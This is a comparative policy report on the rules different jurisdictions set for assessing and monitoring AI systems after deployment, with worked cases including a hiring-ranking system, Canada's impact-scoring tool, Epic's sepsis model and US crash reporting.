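The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 in Chapter IX, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment also left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether providers already have to monitor their systems.

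Read literally, the text suggests that they do. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists both articles as in force since 2 August 2026. It also treats the amendment as bringing these duties forward for some regulated products. The wording offers some support for this, because the original Act delayed the classification of regulated products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, whereas the new text delays only the three sections. Legislators also rewrote part of Article 72 in the same regulation and could have given it a later date. The law firm Steptoe (2026) writes that providers "remain required to maintain a post-market monitoring system and plan", but does not say from when.

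The Commission took the opposite view in its slides of December 2025. It said that Article 6 does not apply until Section 1 does, so no system is high-risk before then. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but they have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. Its example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The same reasoning covers Articles 72 and 73, because both bind only providers of high-risk systems.

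The slides concerned the proposal and do not bind a court, but the final law postpones the same three sections. Other provisions also favour the Commission's reading. Monitoring under Article 72 has to show continued compliance with Section 2, which does not apply yet, and the monitoring plan belongs in technical documentation that nobody has to write yet. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities. It would be odd if a ranking system on sale in 2026 had to meet the monitoring duty now and then became exempt in December 2027.

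The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but this is weak support for the literal reading because it was published before the Commission had proposed any delay. The Commission's later view is more convincing, although only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. If that view is right, Article 72 has not yet required anything of the software company.

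### Monitoring with other people's data

The provider of a hiring system must monitor it, but the employer that deploys it holds the hiring records. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", but does not require them to hand over hiring records. A provider could therefore be responsible for finding a fault that only its customers' records would reveal. Access to data is even more limited for police systems, because the monitoring duty excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement.

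The provider could get more data. It writes the instructions for use, which the employer must follow, and could include a weekly graded sample in them. It could also make data sharing a condition of sale. If the provider pooled results from 20 employers that each graded 50 applications a week, it would have the 2,200 cases it needs for each period in under three weeks instead of 44. However, recruiters at different firms may apply different standards, and a good average could hide a serious fault at one firm.

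Privacy law limits what the parties can share. The new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect bias. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data. The employer could test the rankings for ethnic bias and report the result to the software company, but could not send the company the underlying records to check. Article 4a does not require the employer to run such a test.

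Article 25(4) requires the software company, as the provider, and the AI company, as its supplier, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the software company needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The Act requires no such agreement between the software company and the employer.

### When does an update make a new system?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

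Redesigning the recruiters' screen is not a substantial modification if it leaves oversight unaffected. If the software company starts selling the system to decide promotions, the system's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. Replacing the language model is harder to classify. If the original documentation provided for model updates that pass a stated test, the company can argue that it planned the change. If not, the answer depends on whether the new model "affects" compliance, and the Act does not specify how large a change in accuracy or bias would count. The company makes this judgement itself, and has a financial interest in deciding that no new assessment is necessary. It also may not know that the AI company has replaced the model.

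A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The same happens to an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

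*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

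Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same degree of meeting them. The hospital's system would fail this test unless the provider had set out the changes in advance, because the new fairness constraints and explanations altered the requirements. Under the proposal, the provider has to state what it thinks has stayed constant, and an auditor can then check that. But Ferrario offers the proposal as a conceptual aid and has not tested it on real assessments. Applied strictly, the third condition would make almost every retrained system a new one. Allowing some tolerance would avoid that, but someone would have to decide how much, and the Act leaves that question open.

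The same problem arises between copies of a system. Ferrario imagines a vendor that offers face-recognition systems to two airports. The systems share the same underlying models and passed the same tests, but differ in speed and price. He argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether they are one system or two. For the ranking system, the answer affects whether results from one employer count as evidence about another. Twenty employers may each have chosen different settings, and pooling their data makes sense only if the settings have little effect on the rankings.

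The European Commission treats all versions of a general-purpose model that one provider develops from the same large training run as the same model, and concedes that a better boundary is currently hard to define. This rule does not resolve the question for systems, since an update could leave the model legally unchanged and still make the ranking system non-compliant. In November 2025, the Commission listed guidelines on substantial modification among those it was preparing.

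The exemption for older systems ends when there are "significant changes in their designs", a different phrase from "substantial modification". According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the start date may keep selling others without meeting the new requirements while the design stays the same. A ranking system first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years, while a rival launched in January 2028 would have to comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Sales to private employers have no such end date, which gives the software company a reason to postpone a major redesign or describe it as a minor update.

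## What do other countries ask organisations to assess and monitor?

Most other countries ask less of private companies than the EU's AI Act will. South Korea has a general AI law but has delayed its fines. China concentrates on services that could sway public opinion and on organisations that hold personal data. Canada's directive and the US federal rules bind only the government's own departments. The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore rely mainly on guidance and existing law. The duties of the ranking system's seller and of the employer using it would therefore vary widely by country.

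### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact AI.

High-impact AI means systems in listed fields, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires the company to manage risks, protect users, appoint people to supervise the system and document these measures. The company must also be able to explain the system's results and main criteria, as far as is technically feasible. Article 35 adds an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but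 companies only have to make an effort to carry one out. Their main incentive to do so is that public bodies must give priority to products that have an assessment.

These duties fall on AI developers and on companies that offer products or services built with AI, which the law firm Shin & Kim calls deployers. An employer that uses the ranking system only to fill its own vacancies is probably a "user" under the Act, with no monitoring duties. As in the EU, the software company would have no right to the employer's hiring records.

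Article 32 covers models trained with computing power above a threshold, which the news site AlgeriaTech gives as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the same AI system can fall under both regimes.

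South Korea's penalties are light. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the ministry is expected to order corrections before imposing one. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order among the breaches that attract fines. A company with a poor risk plan would therefore normally be fined only if it ignored a corrective order.

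The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year, which will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Accounts differ on what it suspends. AlgeriaTech describes a pause in fines alone, until 22 January 2027, during which the ministry can still investigate and issue orders. But the US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally defer investigations as well, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Yoo (2026), written just before the law took effect, also reports that both fines and investigations will be delayed. The ministry seems to have kept its powers while announcing that it will rarely use them. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that compare the effect to a "regulatory moratorium".

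### China

China has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued most of the rules as separate regulations, sometimes jointly with other ministries.

China began with algorithm filing, under a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The regulation covers online services that generate, rank, filter or recommend content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. The provider must also update the filing within ten working days of any change and carry out a security assessment. Every provider under the regulation must regularly review its algorithms, data and results. A ranking system that only one employer's recruiters see has little influence on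 public opinion, so the filing duty would probably not apply to it.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing, in practice before launch. Other duties continue for as long as the service runs. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also handle complaints and, during an inspection, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

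The security assessment is unusual in setting numerical thresholds. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, requires providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A chatbot tested on 1,000 questions can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers. The document lists political content first among the risks, which also include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard that takes the same approach took effect in November 2025.

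Hiring systems are more likely to come under the Personal Information Protection Law. An organisation must assess the impact on people before it uses their data for automated decisions, and must keep the assessment for three years. The law also requires regular compliance audits, and a regulation in force since May 2025 sets out how they work. An organisation that handles the data of more than 10 million people must complete an audit at least every two years, while others choose a reasonable interval. All of them may use their own staff to carry out the audits.

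The regulator can order an audit by an outside professional firm if it finds serious risks, if an organisation's processing may harm many people, or if a breach exposes the data of at least a million people (100,000 for sensitive data). The organisation must then fix what the auditor finds and report back. The same firm may not audit an organisation more than three times in a row. A national jobs website could easily pass the 10 million threshold, but a typical employer would not. The audit covers automated decisions, including their fairness and transparency, but its standard is data protection law, so a system that handles everyone's data lawfully could pass even if it ranks the wrong people first.

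### How Canada turns answers into a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, including government hiring decisions. The department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system. The directive dates from 2019, and the government last amended it in June 2025.

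The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. In the 2026 version the calculation works like this:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. They are worth up to 169 points, of which 55 concern data and 52 concern the system's impact on people. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality and privacy, for up to 77 points.
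3. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. It divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level.

The level determines several of the department's duties. The table combines the current bands with the secretariat's guide to peer review and the 2023 text of the directive, from which the last two columns come.

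| Level | Share of maximum | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A person | Treasury Board |

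Under one instruction, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This works against caution on risk questions, where a lower score means lower risk. A department that has never found out whether its supplier's model keeps learning in use gets the same score as one that has established that the model does not.

### One point from a peer review

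According to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assessed a hiring tool it planned to pilot. The tool, Knockri, scores candidates' behaviour in recorded interviews. Interviewing 400 people in person would take more than 400 hours. Staff intended to review every candidate regardless of score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead.

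The tool received a raw impact score of 33 and a safeguard score of 37. The maximums at the time appear to have been 126 and 46, the figures in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scoring page. The sums are then:

- Safeguards: 37 ÷ 46 = 80.4%, just over the 80% line, so the deduction applies.
- Current score: 33 × 0.85 = 28.05, which the form rounds to 28.
- Impact level: 28.05 ÷ 126 = 22.3%, which is Level I.

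At Level I, the secretariat had to publish an explanation of how the tool works, but it did not have to commission a peer review, notify candidates or involve a human in decisions. Without the deduction, the result would have been 33 ÷ 126 = 26.2%, or Level II. One fewer safeguard point would have left the secretariat with 78.3% of the points, so it would have lost the deduction and had to commission a peer review.

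A peer reviewer's first task is to check the answers in the questionnaire. In this case, the department's own answers meant there was no reviewer, though the safeguards may well have been good. The secretariat also maintains the questionnaire and oversees other departments' compliance with it.

Most systems are not so close to a boundary. Public Services and Procurement Canada published a result for another system with the same 37 safeguard points and a raw score of 54. The deduction lowered the score to 46, about 37% of the old maximum, but the system would have been Level II with or without the deduction.

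### Peer review and monitoring in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets a department choose its own reviewers. Reviewers may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a private firm, and should normally have at least five years' relevant experience. The guide recommends choosing people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. They examine the department's documents and, where possible, the model, but need not reproduce the model's results.

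The reviewers for Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* were data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They were somewhat independent of the project, though both departments answer to the same government.

The department must publish the peer review or a plain summary of it before the system goes live, so the review doesn't cover later performance. After launch, the department must check outcomes on a schedule, publish information on how well the system meets its aims, and update the impact assessment regularly and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after significant modifications to a system.

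The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrides the system, and use these records to correct faults. Overrides can substitute for graded cases with little extra effort because staff produce them in the course of their work, but they miss wrongly ranked files that nobody opens. The final amendments strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

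When a department licenses proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to test every released version and to let outsiders audit it, in case an investigation or court case requires this. This right allows audits after release, but no department has to use it on a schedule. A department that breaks the directive faces internal measures under financial administration law.

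### US federal agencies

The US federal government's rules also cover its own systems. A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, civil society and industry. Both memoranda set minimum risk practices that agencies must follow before they use AI.

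Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including on access to employment, housing and credit. A system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback from the public. Intelligence agencies and small pilots certified by an agency's chief AI officer are exempt from these requirements.

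The monitoring rule is broader than Canada's. Agencies must carry out tests and periodic human review, where feasible, and design them to catch unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or context. In the hiring example, such changes would include applicants starting to use chatbots and an AI company replacing its model. An agency that cannot see the model before deployment must send it questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

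Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, so the reviewer has the same employer as the people under review.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. Agencies had to document compliance by 3 April 2026. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB. Agencies must also publish summaries of waivers, and of decisions that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact.

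Some agencies changed their classifications around the deadline. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and that the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses. The changes may have been correct, since a tool that files documents is not necessarily the principal basis for any decision. Still, each agency decides whether its own systems are high-impact, and therefore whether it must meet the requirements for them. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant could not use it to make an agency comply.

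### Colorado and California

No general federal law requires private employers to monitor AI, so their duties depend largely on the state. (California and some other states regulate frontier developers separately.)

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

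Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin says growing concern about over-regulation led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the change.

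Colorado's narrowed AI law applies to tools that process personal data and materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. An employer must tell people that it uses such a tool. CFO Dive reports that if the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role. The employer must also keep records for three years and offer correction and meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

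These rights help individuals but are poorly suited to finding patterns. Suppose the ranking system places applicants with foreign qualifications too low. A rejected applicant can learn that the system contributed to her rejection and ask a person to review the decision, but she cannot see that the same thing happened to 300 others. An impact assessment would have given the employer a reason to look for the pattern. Under the new law, someone has to connect the complaints to find it.

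California has kept its requirement for assessments. Its privacy regulator's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These duties apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy law that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. The businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain it on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

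They must also complete a risk assessment, review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027. The regulator receives a summary and can demand the full document, but the public does not see it.

Whether the ranking system is covered depends on what recruiters do. A human decision-maker must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who reads an application closely meets that test. If nobody opens the files of applicants near the bottom of the list, the system has probably replaced human judgement for those applicants.

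An employer can refuse an applicant's opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer would need evidence of both, so this exception gives it a reason to test the tool. California's civil rights regulations also encourage testing. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and in a discrimination case a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently. Four years of data is enough to detect the kind of slow decline that might not show up in six months of logs, the EU minimum.

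### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It argued that these regulators understand how AI is used in their sectors, and that rigid new legislation could hold back innovation and soon be out of date. For the ranking system, the relevant bodies are the data protection and equality regulators. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. Government policy also requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

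Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, is mainly meant to promote research and use. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give guidance, but the law contains no fines. Voluntary guidelines for business give detailed advice on monitoring and risk management. The government reasoned that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, that many of its people were anxious about it, and that existing law and guidelines could deal with the risks without discouraging investment.

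Singapore has put more effort into testing. In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a toolkit that combines technical tests with checks of a company's processes. Companies use it voluntarily, so one that expects a bad result can decline. In 2025 a pilot scheme paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Officials have argued that existing laws already cover many harms and that good testing methods should come before binding rules.

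Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Which differences matter?

| Jurisdiction | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Self-assessment | Continuing monitoring | Outside review | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI developers and companies offering AI products | Listed high-impact use, or training above 10²⁶ operations | Classification and risk plan; rights assessment encouraged | Risk management; incident monitoring above the threshold | No audit required | Notice to users | Up to 30 million won, deferred until at least January 2027 |
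| China: online services | Providers of services to the public | Power to influence opinion, for filing and assessment | Security assessment and algorithm report | Algorithm reviews; correction of illegal content | Regulator examines filings | Regulator lists filed services | Warnings, fines, suspension |
| China: personal data | Organisations that handle it | Automated decisions; size, for audit frequency | Impact assessment | Regular compliance audits | Regulator can order an outside audit | None required | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
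| Canada | Federal departments | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Scored questionnaire | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Peer review before launch, from Level II | Assessments and reviews | Internal government measures |
| US federal agencies | The agencies | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Impact assessment | Tests and human review | Reviewer inside the agency | Inventories and waiver summaries | Agency must stop using the system |
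| Colorado, from January 2027 | Businesses using covered tools | Tool materially influences a decision | No impact assessment | No general duty; records for three years | No audit required | Notice to people affected | Consumer protection law |
| California, from January 2027 | Businesses under state privacy law | Tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Risk assessment | Review every three years and after material changes | No audit required | Notice to people affected | Fine for each violation |
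| UK, Japan, Singapore | Mostly those under existing law | Varies by law | Mostly voluntary, except under data protection and similar laws | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary testing | Mostly voluntary | Existing law; none in Japan's AI law |

Laws use different labels for largely the same sensitive uses of AI. "High-risk", "high-impact" and "consequential" all cover hiring, and the uses listed under each label overlap heavily on lending, education and health. "Impact assessments" and "risk assessments" are also similar documents that set out a system's purpose, its data, the possible harms and the safeguards.

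Jurisdictions differ in how much a system must influence a decision before their rules apply. Canada's directive applies if a system merely supports a decision, and Colorado's law applies if it materially influences one. The US federal rules apply only if the system is a principal basis for the decision, and California's only if it entirely or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer whose recruiters read every application and use the scores as one input among several would probably fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules on automated decisions.

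Some terms also mean different things in different countries. An impact assessment is optional in practice for a Korean company, whereas a Canadian department must complete one, score it and publish it. In a US agency, an independent reviewer can be a colleague. In Canada, the reviewers can be data scientists from another ministry, and in China, the reviewer can be a professional firm that the regulator has ordered an organisation to hire. Only the Chinese procedure regularly allows an authority to make a private company use an outside auditor after release, and it concerns personal data. None of the regimes in the table requires private employers to commission routine independent bias audits, although New York City requires such audits for some hiring tools.

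Publishing an assessment lets outsiders check it. Anyone can recalculate the Knockri score and see how close it came to the boundary. California's assessments may be more thorough, but an applicant or researcher cannot tell.

None of these regimes specifies how many cases an organisation must check after launch or how large a rise in errors it must be able to detect, and neither does Article 72 in the EU. China's 1,000-question test comes closest, but it measures unacceptable answers, not whether a system chooses the right people.

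## What do the older rules for medical devices, cars and banks show?

US regulators monitored automated systems in medicine, transport and banking before general AI laws existed, and their rules were more specific than those laws about what to count. Device makers report deaths, injuries and malfunctions, car companies report crashes, and banks compare their models' predictions with what borrowers later did. Crash reports help the regulator find dangerous faults but cannot show which company is safest. Device reports miss many of the ways AI performs badly. Bank validation comes closest to measuring accuracy, but the US guidance on it is not binding and leaves out generative AI.

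### Reports of harm from medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which it designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

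For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275. The researchers say fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure looks too high, because the four most-reported types of device in their own table account for only 82%.

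A large number of reports does not prove that a device is bad. Nobody knows how often doctors and patients used each device, and some manufacturers may be more careful about reporting than others.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, which matters for AI because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

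The categories can also mislead. Both "deaths" involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. One "injury" followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly gave a patient the all-clear, which the company traced to a human analyst's mistake. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

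Better forms could fix some of this. A harder problem is that some AI faults never appear in any single case. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because one in five patients given an 80% chance should be healthy. Drift is not a reportable event either. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results.

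### What a hospital found in its own records

The best-known example of an AI fault that shows up only across many patients came from a hospital's own data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. MedCity News (2021) wrongly reported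 that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. Epic's own studies at three sites had found areas under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

The practical results were worse than these figures may suggest. At the standard alert setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to a summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis, so in every 1,000 stays the model caught about 23 of 70 cases, missed the other 47 and raised about 170 false alarms.

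According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also miss more cases. Epic's results differed from the researchers' partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the researchers used clinical signs. One researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so an alert then tells the doctor little.

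In 2022 Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, and this time the outside results roughly matched the developer's.

| Version | Developer's figure | Outside results |
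|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.65 in the pooled studies |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across four health systems |

False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the second version to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cutoff score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get very different results. The study may also make the model look better than it is, because its definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering tests and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do.

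More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The problem would have been hard to find through adverse-event reports, because each missed patient looks like an isolated wrong prediction. The researchers found it because they had the scores, the outcomes and the total number of patients.

### Approving changes in advance

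The FDA has gone further than the EU in checking updates before they are released. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without applying again.

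Under the FDA's procedure, the maker of a tool that spots strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, and promise to release the new version only if it still finds 90% of strokes in a fixed test. Someone outside the company reads the plan before any retrained version is released. The EU's AI Act also treats planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones, but the seller of a hiring system writes and approves its own plan.

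These plans cover changes the manufacturer makes to the device but do not detect changes in the patients. In January 2025, the FDA warned in draft guidance that performance may degrade in use and said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring it (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The agency later asked the public how to measure performance after release. In its account of that request, the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that current evaluation methods cannot predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

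The FDA is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them that covers post-market monitoring, among other topics (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The paper drew hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

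The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that regulators have had no central way to track how more than 1,600 authorised AI devices perform in use.

### Crash reports without miles

The car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports since 2021. Its order names the companies that must report. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a person to pay attention throughout.

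NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if driving automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes of these systems go into a monthly report, usually if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

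The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that agency staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after major crashes. The agency also dropped duplicate reports and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. It now expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

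Investigators can use the reports to spot patterns of unsafe driving even without a crash rate. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, including some in which cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

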